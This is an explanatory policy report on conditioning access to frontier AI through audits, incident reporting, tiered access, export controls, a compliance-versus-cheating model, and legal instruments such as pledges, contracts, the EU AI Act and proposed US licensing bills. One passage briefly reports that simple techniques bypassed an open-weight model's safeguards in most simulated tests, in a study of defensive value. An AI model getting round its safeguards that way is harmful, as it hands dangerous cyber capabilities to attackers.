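# Conditions attached to access to frontier AI: audit rights, incident reporting and tiered access

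## What it means to make access conditional

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that run on them. Few companies can build such models, and those companies depend on chips from even fewer suppliers. Governments decide where the chips may go, and in 2026 the US government showed that it could also decide who may use a model already on sale. Whoever controls access to the chips or models can make that access conditional. A condition of access is an obligation that a company, a person or a state must accept, and keep meeting, to gain or keep access.

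Three such obligations recur in the laws, contracts and proposals for frontier AI: allowing outside audits, reporting incidents, and accepting tiered access. How much a provider can ask for depends a good deal on what it is withholding.

### What a provider can withhold

Building a frontier model takes compute, the processing power of very large numbers of specialised chips. A developer can buy the chips from makers such as Nvidia and AMD or rent time on them from a cloud company, and in either case a government may have the power to license the sale. AI developers, data-centre operators and countries that want a data centre on their own soil all seek this access. Sellers and the governments that license them have strong leverage because there are so few other sellers. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put many steps of the AI supply chain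 at one to three companies each, against 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of nuclear exporters. Belfield acknowledges assuming that progress will keep depending on ever more compute. Better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the leverage.

Customers can use a finished model in two ways. They can download its weights, the numbers that training produced, and run them on their own machines, or they can send requests to a copy that stays on the developer's servers. Shevlane (2022) named the second arrangement and set out its theory in *Structured Access*. It lets a developer offer use of the model without handing over a file that people can copy. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining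 the model to remove its safeguards or building a copy without them.

Shevlane argues against sharing even part of the file because doing so offers no middle ground between no access and full access. Microsoft researchers who worried about the offensive output of their chatbot DialoGPT published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, and then they could use it without restriction. The developer also cannot take back a file once it is shared, and any recipient can pass it on. With a hosted model, the developer can watch how people use it, block a user, or withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

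An obvious objection to conditional access is that it concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest. Shevlane accepted this but replied that governments could set the rules for access. On this view, open release lets each user use the technology freely but gives them no say over how others use it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further, proposing that regulators run the tiers themselves.

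Governments, as well as developers, can already decide who gets access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Anthropic cut off all its customers to be sure of complying. The department lifted the order on 30 June. The weights stayed in the United States throughout, and only the ability to use them crossed borders, as Tech Policy Press points out about hosted models of this kind.

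A seat in an organisation, which existing members grant to newcomers, is harder to value than a shipment of chips. It can bring information, influence over rules and sometimes a share in the technology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, asks applicant firms for evidence that they can build or deploy frontier models and that their safety reviews can delay or stop a release, according to its *Membership* page. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) classified fifteen international AI governance bodies and instruments by how they admit members. Four screen for shared values, four are open to any state, and the rest go by region, capability or looser club membership. Belfield proposes a joint project of the United States and its allies to train frontier models, with access to chips as a main reason to join.

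The roles of provider and seeker can change, even within one month. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the US government sought access to certain advanced models before their release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes a voluntary framework in which developers may show the government these models for a review of up to 30 days. Ten days after signing the order, the government was denying access to foreigners.

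### Duties and conditions

A condition binds only those who accept the offer it is attached to. If a laboratory offers a university access to its model on stated terms, the university can decline and go without the model, and it has done nothing wrong. A legal duty, such as the one Illinois's audit law imposes, binds everyone the law covers, whether or not they want anything from the lawmaker, and anyone who ignores it has broken the law.

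Almost every important rule for frontier AI falls on both sides of this line. For example, the American rule of January 2026 on chips for China starts from a plain duty not to export certain chips without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that issues the licences, then set out conditions under which applications for chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 get case-by-case review instead of the earlier presumption of refusal. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include sufficient supply in the United States, third-party testing there, and safeguards on who the customers are and who can use the chips remotely. The exporter certifies that it meets them. The recipient must in effect satisfy the US government that it has a working compliance framework, according to another law firm, Morgan Lewis (2026).

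Export controls work through the exporter because American regulators have little direct authority over a data centre in China. They can punish an American exporter, and the exporter can decline to ship. The obligation follows the goods abroad, so *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats the export-control regime as an existing system of conditional access.

A legal duty can also be a condition of access to a market. The EU's AI Act empowers the European Commission's AI Office to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models, as RUSI notes. Companies that sell in Europe are legally required to comply, so compliance is one of the terms of entry for an American company deciding whether to sell there.

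Ease of enforcement is another reason to combine legal duties with conditions on access. Prosecuting a company for breaking a duty is slow, whereas refusing it the next shipment of chips takes only a decision. Belfield's scheme for domestic regulation relies on such refusals to prevent developers that will not submit to oversight from accumulating the chips for a frontier training run.

A company can decline some offers only in theory. The order of 2 June states that it creates no mandatory licensing, yet HSF Kramer still puts "voluntary" in quotation marks. RUSI concludes from the directive that followed that a government can also command what a company has been offering freely. Anthropic was in an especially weak position to refuse, since the government had earlier labelled it a supply-chain risk. Whether an obligation is really a condition depends on what happens to a party that refuses,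 which the text of the rule may not determine.

### What the obligations are for

An audit right gives an outsider the legal or contractual power to examine non-public systems, records and staff and to report what it finds. It exists because the party being examined would otherwise be the only witness to its own conduct. In 2024 the United States opened a programme that let approved data centres abroad receive controlled chips. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists on-site compliance reviews among the programme's possible terms, along with extensive security and new reporting requirements. An inspector on site can check whether the chips are still there, which a customs form can't show because it records only their arrival.

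Incident reporting covers what happens between audits. A company must tell a named recipient about harmful or dangerous events within a set time. Some schemes also cover near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law imposes this as a duty, but a cloud company could make the same requirement a condition of renting out its chips. Reporting is meant to let others learn of a failure before they suffer it themselves, but the company that knows the most about the failure is usually the one that loses by reporting it.

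Tiered access is mainly meant to prevent harm. It gives different users or countries different levels of access, with obligations that rise with the level, so that vetted users get a dangerous capability before everyone else does. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, call each way of giving a user access to a model an "access style" and the full set an "access regime". In their example, a company gives the weights to a government safety institute, lets trusted researchers fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes), and offers the public a chat window. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic was limiting Mythos to trusted partners such as banks and big technology companies, and had just added 150 organisations (Fortune, 2026).

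### From GPT-2 to 2026

The practice goes back to GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs but would now seem weak. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes this staged release. Meanwhile OpenAI offered research partners early access under a contract whose terms look familiar today. A partner could use the model only for approved research and could not pass it on. It had to send an update every four weeks and submit each manuscript for safety review 30 days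 before sending it to a publisher. A material breach ended the agreement if the partner had not put it right within 30 days of written notice. The partner's liability was unlimited and OpenAI's was not, which suggests that OpenAI had the stronger bargaining position. That advantage did not last, because students at two universities replicated GPT-2 within the year, and one group published its version, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that withholding the model would no longer stop a motivated actor.

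Shevlane later classed GPT-2 as selective disclosure and reserved the term "structured access" for arrangements like that of its successor, GPT-3, which stayed on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI approved the users, sorted uses into safe, forbidden and case-by-case, and could cut off anyone who broke the rules. Stability AI had less success controlling access to its image model Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after its hosted release in 2022, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In these cases developers set the conditions for their users. Governments then applied the method to whole countries. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, now defunct, sorted countries into tiers for access to chips and models and attached security and reporting safeguards, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* entry. After the directive of June 2026, Chicago Policy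 Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicted a regime in which different countries receive different versions of the same American model. Developers were also taking on obligations. In September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators. In November the United States, India and eight other countries declared the protection of AI supply chains a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

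### Where a condition can fail

A condition can fail in four ways. The party seeking access can refuse it, accept it and break it without being detected, get the same thing by a route the condition does not cover, or break it openly without penalty.

Whether a party refuses the conditions depends on what it can still get without accepting them. RUSI expects countries that doubt their access to American models to rely more on open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. States that dislike a values test may find an alternative in WAICO, the organisation China proposed in 2025, which would be designed to admit any sovereign state.

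Breaches can go undetected, a problem OpenAI faced with GPT-2. Its staff monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse. They also acknowledged that well-resourced groups, such as those working for states, were far harder to observe. The lack of observed misuse is therefore about as consistent with successful concealment as with good behaviour.

A company can evade conditions on access without breaking any promise. If it cannot import a chip, it may be able to rent time on the same chip in another country. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) believes that remote access currently falls outside US export-control jurisdiction. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would bring it in. The equivalent for models is distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. This produces a rough copy that is not subject to the original's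 terms.

A recipient can openly breach conditions without consequence when the provider cannot or will not withdraw access. A developer can switch off a hosted model at once but cannot recall a model file it has released. For chips, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would carry out very large training runs only under a time-limited cryptographic licence, so the authority could punish a breach by not renewing the licence. Voluntary pledges have no such mechanism. President Trump called the September accord "morally binding", and according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, its terms leave the companies to police themselves. A signatory that skipped its audits would risk embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law later, which the text leaves room for.

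## When it pays to accept a condition and when it pays to break it

A company or country offered conditional access must decide whether to sign and, once it has the access, whether to keep its promise. Simple arithmetic shows how much the two answers can differ.

### The two thresholds

Let V be what a year of access is worth to the party, minus the price. Let O be the value of its outside option, the best it can do without the access, perhaps with an older chip, a rival's model or a free download. Let C be the cost of complying, including staff time, delays and any business the party has to turn away.

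A party that means to keep its word gets V − C if it signs and O if it refuses. It signs when V − C is at least O, or, rearranged, when

C ≤ V − O

A party that goes without access would lose V − O, so an honest party will spend at most that much on compliance.

Now suppose the party has signed and is thinking of skipping the obligation, which would save it C. Let p be the chance that someone detects the breach, and q the chance that the provider, knowing of the breach, actually cuts the party off. The cheat then loses access with probability p × q and falls back on O. Its expected payoff is V − p × q × (V − O), against V − C for complying. Complying is at least as good when

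C ≤ p × q × (V − O)

Unless detection and exclusion are both certain, the second threshold is lower than the first. When the cost of compliance falls between them, a party gains by signing and complying, but gains more by signing and cheating. When the cost is above both, an honest party won't sign, but one that plans to cheat still will, because it doesn't expect to bear that cost. A demanding condition with weak enforcement can therefore leave mostly applicants who plan to cheat.

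Suppose V = 100, O = 60, C = 10, p = 0.5 and q = 0.4. A party that intends to comply would sign at any cost up to 40, so it accepts a cost of 10. Once it has signed, though, it is better off complying only if the cost is at most 0.5 × 0.4 × 40 = 8, so it cheats. Better audits that raise p to 0.7 lift this threshold to 11.2, and the party complies. If a better free model then raises O to 70, the threshold falls to 8.4 and the party cheats again, even though the audits haven't changed.

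| Case | V − O | p × q | Highest cost at which it complies | Payoff from complying | Expected payoff from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 0.20 | 8 | 90 | 92 |
| Detection rises to 0.7 | 40 | 0.28 | 11.2 | 90 | 88.8 |
| Outside option then rises to 70 | 30 | 0.28 | 8.4 | 90 | 91.6 |

The payoffs differ by a point or two in a hundred, and nobody can estimate the value of access to a frontier model that finely. The arithmetic is more useful for showing which changes matter. Because p and q multiply, a perfect audit achieves nothing if the provider never acts on it. With q stuck at 0.4, even certain detection cannot secure compliance once O passes 75, whereas an honest party would go on signing until O reached 90. In that range more auditing is wasted money, and the provider has to make exclusion likelier or the obligation cheaper. (Why q is often low is a matter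 for the discussion of suspension and exclusion.)

The second threshold draws on the economist Gary Becker's argument in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that offenders weigh what they gain against the chance and severity of punishment. In Becker's setting, the state chooses the severity. Here the severity is V − O, and the provider controls only part of it because someone else can improve the outside option at any time. A fine partly solves this problem. If every detected breach in the starting case also brought a fine of 5, the threshold would be 0.5 × (0.4 × 40 + 5) = 10.5, which is enough for compliance. This is a reason to back a condition of access with a legal duty when the provider is a government that can impose one.

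### Repeated dealings, mistakes and bystanders

The calculation covers a single year, but most parties want access next year too. Suppose exclusion is permanent and the party gives next year a weight d relative to this one, the year after that d × d, and so on. Being caught now costs it V − O this year and V − C − O in every later year. Working that through, the compliance threshold becomes

C ≤ p × q × (V − O) / (1 − d × (1 − p × q))

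If the party gives the future no weight, d is zero and the old threshold returns. As d approaches 1, the threshold rises towards V − O and the gap between signing and complying closes. In the starting case, a weight of 0.25 brings the threshold to exactly 10, and a weight of 0.5 brings it to about 13. Repeated dealings can therefore replace much of what an auditor does, but only if the provider doesn't let the party back in after a few months and the access stays valuable. Neither is safe to assume in AI, where the best available model can become middling within a year.

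Reputation has the same effect. If one cloud company expels a developer for hiding an incident, other cloud companies, insurers and customers may become wary of the developer, which would then lose more than V − O. The provider's reputation matters too, because cutting off one prominent cheat raises every other party's estimate of q.

By contrast, auditors' honest mistakes lower the threshold. Auditors sometimes accuse a party that has done nothing wrong, and if the provider acts on the accusation, complying no longer guarantees access. If f is the chance of a false accusation in a year, the threshold becomes (p − f) × q × (V − O). With p at 0.7, q at 0.4 and O at 60, a false-accusation rate of 0.1 lowers the threshold from 11.2 to 9.6, and a party facing a cost of 10 goes back to cheating. Auditors who catch more breaches by accusing more readily may therefore not deter more cheating, because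 f rises along with p.

The last and most serious omission is the harm that a breach does to others, since V, O and C are all values to the party itself. A firm that skips its security checks saves the cost of the checks, but if a stolen model later helps someone attack a hospital, the hospital bears the damage. The thresholds predict what the firm will do, but how much to spend on enforcement also depends on the hospital's losses. For the same reason, a provider that loses little itself from a breach will tend to spend too little on detection.

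### What climate clubs add

A country that refuses the conditions of a safety agreement can free-ride, because it still benefits if everyone else is careful. In 1965 the economist James Buchanan published an early economic theory of clubs, which are voluntary groups that share the cost of something their members benefit from. Nordhaus (2015) used the idea in *Climate Clubs* to explain why climate treaties fail and how one might succeed. In his account, a successful club has a benefit to share, and every member is better off after paying dues. The club can exclude or penalise outsiders cheaply, and no member wants to leave.

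In the proposed climate club, each member keeps its domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum, and all members charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members, regardless of how much carbon went into the goods. The tariff is meant to make staying out expensive by taxing trade, which countries value for other reasons. Nordhaus calls this an external penalty. Access to chips could play the same role as trade in an agreement on AI safety, as it would in Belfield's schemes.

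Nordhaus tested the rule in a simulation of 15 regions, with four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from zero to 10 percent. In one example, the United States decides whether to join when all other high-income countries have joined and the carbon price is $25 a ton. With no tariff, joining leaves it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4 percent tariff, joining leaves it $44.1 billion a year better off. The tariff lowers O, because the United States loses $15.6 billion a year as an outsider, and raises V, because as a member it gains $36.7 billion a year from levying the tariff on countries still outside.

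No region joined in any simulation with a zero tariff. With a target carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of 2 or 3 percent achieved all or nearly all the possible gains, and at $50 a tariff of about 5 percent came close. At $100 the club mostly failed, and even a 10 percent tariff did not get every region to join. The cost of complying rises steeply with the carbon price, while the cost of staying out does not depend on it. When many regions prefer paying the tariff to joining, the club is small, its tariff covers little trade, and staying out becomes even cheaper. At mid-range tariffs, the world's average carbon price was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one.

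This part carries over best to AI. A modest obligation backed by a modest penalty can keep a large group of parties in an agreement. A provider that demands much more may achieve less overall, because each refusal weakens the penalty the next party faces for refusing. This suggests starting with obligations that are easy to meet, such as incident reports, before asking for intrusive ones.

The parallel has limits. Nordhaus assumed that trade law would forbid outsiders to retaliate, which is a strong assumption for a small club facing large outsiders. The simulation also assumed that countries carry out the treaties they sign, so it bears on the first threshold but doesn't cover a country that joins and then quietly ignores its carbon price. Tariffs also differ from most penalties because a small tariff benefits the country that levies it, at least in the trade models Nordhaus used, so members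 are glad to punish. A chip maker that cuts off a customer loses the sale. This is closer to Nordhaus's contrasting case of European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which raise energy prices in Europe.

### The outside option in late 2026

For anyone who wants a finished model, the main alternative to accepting a provider's conditions is an open-weight model, and the best of these are Chinese. How good they are depends on the measure. For each major open-weight release, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score on a common index. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows daily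 until the next release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap is not clearly closing on this measure. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. As Raschka notes, the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably longer.

On cyber tasks the open models are further behind. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI, found a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are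 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

A lag in months is a poor guide to O, however, because the loss from using an older model depends on the job. A company that answers customers' questions about bookings may lose nothing by using an open model with last summer's abilities, and it saves money. If the open model is cheap enough, O exceeds V for that job and even a light condition is not worth accepting.

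American companies seem to be making this calculation already. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report in November, after a seven-month investigation with case studies of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that firms from start-ups to the Fortune 500 are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are inexpensive, customisable and competitive with leading American systems. The chairmen regard the trend as a danger and had little reason to praise the models, so their account of why firms choose them is more believable. But three case studies can't show how common the practice is, and the chairmen say much of the use is hard to track.

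Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on infrastructure in the United States, where an assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. This matters more here than the scale, because it shows that the outside option can come with no continuing relationship, and so no account to suspend or supplier to pressure.

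The option may get worse. The chairmen report that newer licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, firms would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would become outdated. Their next-best choice would be American open-weight models, which by Raschka's figures are about three months further behind, so O would fall, but not drastically.

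*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports twelve recommendations from the chairmen. One of them, barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, would lower O for the firms that do such work. Another, an American open-weight initiative, would raise O for everybody. The initiative may still be a good idea for other reasons, such as reducing dependence on China, but it would weaken any condition that American developers attach to models of similar ability.

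### How long a restriction keeps its value

Conditions on access to dangerous abilities can work until an open model catches up. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to vetted partners because the model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis that Anthropic itself published, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after the announcement, the same analysis found strong abilities of this kind in GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu had released for anyone to download. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests.

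The House chairmen concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. This conflicts less than it seems to with Barry's average lag of six to seven months, because the lag in one skill can be shorter than the average across many cyber tasks. For a restriction on one skill, only the lag in that skill matters. Before GLM-5.3, a security team that wanted such a tool had good reason to accept Anthropic's vetting. Afterwards, it could get a similar tool without vetting, and V − O shrank to the difference in quality and support. The five months were still useful because defenders used them to find flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

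Some parties sign to improve their outside option, O. The House chairmen cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to distill American models. The thresholds above understate the temptation to do this, because the party saves the cost of compliance and also raises its O with each month of access. It therefore has less to lose when the provider expels it. If it then publishes the weights of its distilled model, O rises for everyone else too.

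Access to chips leaves the provider in a stronger position. A developer that wants to train the next model can't use a downloaded one instead, and Chinese chips are so far only a partial substitute for American ones. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) repeats an earlier description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", and the first two properties should raise p and q. Belfield adds that oversight would cost a small fraction of a frontier developer's spending on development. Suppose the obligation costs 1 percent of what the chips are worth to the developer, and its outside option is worth half as much as the chips. A 2 percent chance of losing access is then enough to make compliance worthwhile. On assumptions like these, mediocre inspection could be enough to hold a frontier developer to its terms, but a firm that is content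 with an older model could have little reason to comply even if inspection were very good.

A provider that uses its power to exclude may weaken that power. After the June 2026 directive to Anthropic, RUSI warned that such restrictions would encourage other countries to build their own AI. It pointed to a European package on technological sovereignty and to a British industrial coalition planning a "fully sovereign" frontier model, though it doubted that either would bring real independence. In the starting case above, a provider that raises q from 0.4 to 0.7 lifts the compliance threshold from 8 to 14. If this leads the other party to invest until its outside option is worth 75, the threshold falls to 8.75 and that party cheats again.

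## What gives a condition legal force: pledges, contracts, market rules and licences

A party keeps a burdensome promise only if it expects to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Much of that loss depends on the promise's legal form, which determines who may act on a breach and what they can take away. Public pledges are the weakest form, since no court will enforce them, and licences are the strongest, since the activity is illegal without one.

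### The public pledge

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. Each company committed to form an internal team that monitors the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, put technical safety controls in place, and have an independent board committee review compliance. The accord set no dates, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it carries no penalties.

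The dates came on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for the technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

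This pledge would be hard to break in a way that anyone could prove. It sets a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for finishing the audit, so a company could hire one on 30 December, give it little to look at, and still meet the deadline. The minimum standards are internal, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company has met them.

Nobody can sue over a nonbinding accord, but other laws can still apply to what a company says about it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and securities law forbids misleading investors. These rules apply more readily to a false statement, such as a claim to have hired an auditor, than to a promise a company made honestly and later dropped. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million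 per violation. A voluntary promise that a company writes into its framework therefore becomes a legal duty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies published safety frameworks as the centre of an emerging consensus on regulation. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing its law to matter well beyond the state.

The accord's signatories must also consider what else the government can do to them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the task force began work in October, it told the laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Four months earlier, the same administration had made Anthropic withdraw two models. It treated OpenAI more gently that summer. At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for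 a few trusted partners, and in July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that this formalised government approval of releases. If so, that approval is a licence without a published test or a right of appeal. Such pressure may well make companies keep their pledges, but the government can also apply it to a company that has kept them all, which weakens the incentive to keep them.

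### Contracts and procurement terms

A contract lets the access provider enforce its conditions. If a cloud company's terms require a developer to report incidents, the cloud company can end the service after a breach and sue for its losses. Usually nobody else can enforce those terms. A hospital harmed by a stolen model, for example, has no claim under the contract between the developer and its cloud company, although it might sue one of them for negligence.

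Damages are a weak deterrent here because they compensate the provider for its loss, and a cloud company whose tenant hides a near miss has probably lost nothing. The provider also can't simply write a fine into the contract, like the fine of 5 that secured compliance in the starting case above. American courts enforce a sum fixed in advance if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if its purpose is to punish. English courts have been more permissive since 2015, when the UK Supreme Court allowed such sums if they protect a legitimate interest and are not out of all proportion to it. Cutting off access is therefore usually the only serious sanction, and the provider loses a customer by using it. If a firm signed up through fraudulent accounts in another country, the provider may not know whom to sue.

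Governments have more power when they are the customer. Procurement terms are contract terms, but in the United States the False Claims Act also backs them. A contractor that knowingly bills the government while hiding a breach of an important term can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee who knows of the breach can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, so staff as well as auditors can expose a contractor. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had not met the cybersecurity requirements in 15 contracts with the Defense Department and NASA. A former chief information officer of its research laboratory brought the case and received $250,000.

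The Supreme Court limited this route in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A hidden breach counts only if it was material to the government's decision to pay, and an agency's paying in full despite knowing of a breach is strong evidence that the breach was immaterial. An agency that overlooks missed audits because the model is good therefore weakens any later case.

Procurement terms for AI already exist. A July 2025 executive order on ideological neutrality in language models directed agencies to write its principles into their contracts, and to charge a supplier the cost of removing its model if they terminate for non-compliance. The House chairmen's proposal to bar Chinese models from federal contract work would also work through procurement. Such terms give the government no leverage over a company that doesn't need its business, and little over a company whose products it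 depends on.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour gives legal protection to those who meet stated requirements and does not change anyone else's legal position. Under Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity safe harbour, a company whose security programme conforms to a recognised framework can use that as a defence when people sue it for negligence after a data breach. No inspector checks the programme, so a company that stops conforming may find out only in court that it has lost the defence.

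A safe harbour protects developers only from the lawsuits it blocks, so where courts rarely hold developers liable, it gives them little reason to accept an audit. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a related point in its June annotations to a blueprint for governing frontier AI. The blueprint relied on liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, to give its other obligations consequences, but it stated liability as a single principle and left others to write the standard.

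Protection from lawsuits gives a company little extra reason to guard against a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over, because it can't pay out more than it has. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes states building markets for voluntary verification of everyday risks, such as unreliable business agents. It argues that catastrophic risks are too consequential to leave optional, and the limit on what a company can pay supports that claim. Safe harbours with out-of-date requirements can also give a careless company that meets them a defence against its own victims.

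### The price of selling in Europe

The EU's AI Act sets conditions for access to a market of some 450 million people. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

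Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million for each violation under SB 53. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a developer for breaking the substantive rules, withholding documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access for an evaluation. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The developer has a right to be heard before any fine and can challenge the decision at the EU's Court of Justice.

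A company that dislikes these terms can stay out of the European market or offer less there. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from the EU because of the unpredictable regulatory environment. The market is large enough that few developers will abandon it, but delaying a launch hurts them much less than leaving would, and part of the harm falls on European customers.

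The Act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it has legal effects. It sets out practical measures on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security. Until the EU publishes formal technical standards, a developer can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must use other adequate means to show that it complies. The Commission has told such companies to expect more requests for information, and suggested that they compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine.

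Signing does not give a developer a safe harbour. Only the formal standards, once they exist, will create a legal presumption that a developer complies, and a signatory that breaks the Act can still be liable for the full fine. Signing mostly gives a company a known checklist and an easier relationship with the regulator. That was enough for most large developers, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2025. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainties and measures that it said went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission had also promised leniency to signatories that were trying in good faith to carry out their commitments, but only for the first year, which ended on the day the fines began.

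### Licences, and four plans for American law

Under market rules like Europe's, a developer may sell its model until a regulator objects, whereas under a licensing system it must get the regulator's approval first.

The United States already has one licensing power it can use against a frontier model. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) identifies the June directive to Anthropic as an "is-informed" letter, a Commerce Department notice telling a particular company that it now needs an export licence for a particular product. The department can send one without writing a new regulation or going to court, and a wilful violation of export-control law carries up to 20 years in prison. It is less clear whether this law was meant for such a use. In August, senators asked the administration which legal authorities it meant to invoke for restrictions on model access, and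 whether it would use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

Three proposals in Congress would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government a specific power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three: the revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Anthropic has circulated a fourth plan, a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October.

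| Proposal | Who evaluates | Who can block a model | On what basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department | Danger; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | Government safety standards, or an emergency |
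| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators registered with Commerce | A court, at the government's request | Imminent risk above a fixed threshold |

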